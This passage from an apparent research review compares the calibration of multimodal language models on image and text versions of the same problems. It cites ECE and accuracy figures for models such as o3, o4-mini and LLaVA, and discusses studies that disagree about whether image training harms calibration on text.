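ECE was higher on images than on text for 12 of the 14 models, but the ratio in the table is nearly the same on both for most models. Assuming o1, GPT-4.1, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was 95–97% on images and 97–99% on text. That is a drop of only 1 to 3 points on images, while their accuracy dropped by 11 to 25 points. The models were worse calibrated on images mainly because they made more mistakes there and didn't lower their confidence to match. Qwen2-VL 7B fits this explanation because it was the only model that was more accurate on images, and its ECE was lower on them.

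The other exception is o3, which was underconfident on easy text problems. It solved 99.3% of the mathematics problems in text form but had an ECE of 0.075 on them. Its overall ECE on images was very low partly because calibration errors on different kinds of problem cancelled out. On three of the four kinds, its ECE was higher than the overall figure.

The image and text forms contain the same information, but they aren't equally hard. Counting the bends in a plotted curve is different from finding them in a formula. A fairer test of how images affect calibration would use problems that a model solves equally often in both forms. o4-mini came close to equal accuracy on the science questions, with 93.3% on images and 94.0% on text. Its ECE was 0.022 on images and 0.026 on text.

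LLaVA gave the opposite result when text replaced photographs. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, asked it 4,500 questions about photographs, then replaced each photograph with a written description, and finally with a new picture that an image generator made from the description:

| Input with the question | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 88.3 | 0.088 |
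| Description | 72.3 | 0.254 |
| Picture generated from the description | 84.4 | 0.149 |

The generated picture can't contain more information about the photograph than the description does, so lost detail doesn't explain the whole fall in accuracy. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model needs visual input to give reliable confidence. But if LLaVA was overconfident throughout, its average confidence stayed between 97% and 99% in all three cases, and only its accuracy changed much.

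Studies disagree about whether learning to process images harms a language model's calibration on text. Kim and colleagues compared LLaVA with Vicuna, the language model inside it, on multiple-choice questions without pictures. LLaVA's ECE was 0.420 and Vicuna's was 0.201. In an earlier study, Chen and colleagues compared the same two models on one of the same tests, MMLU, and found ECEs of 0.224 and 0.213. LLaVA was less accurate than Vicuna in Kim's study (40% against 54%) but more accurate in Chen's (42% against 38%), so differences in the question samples or the prompts must have affected the results. The difference in ECE also shrank from 22 points to 5 when Kim and colleagues based confidence on semantic entropy instead of the probabilities of the options.
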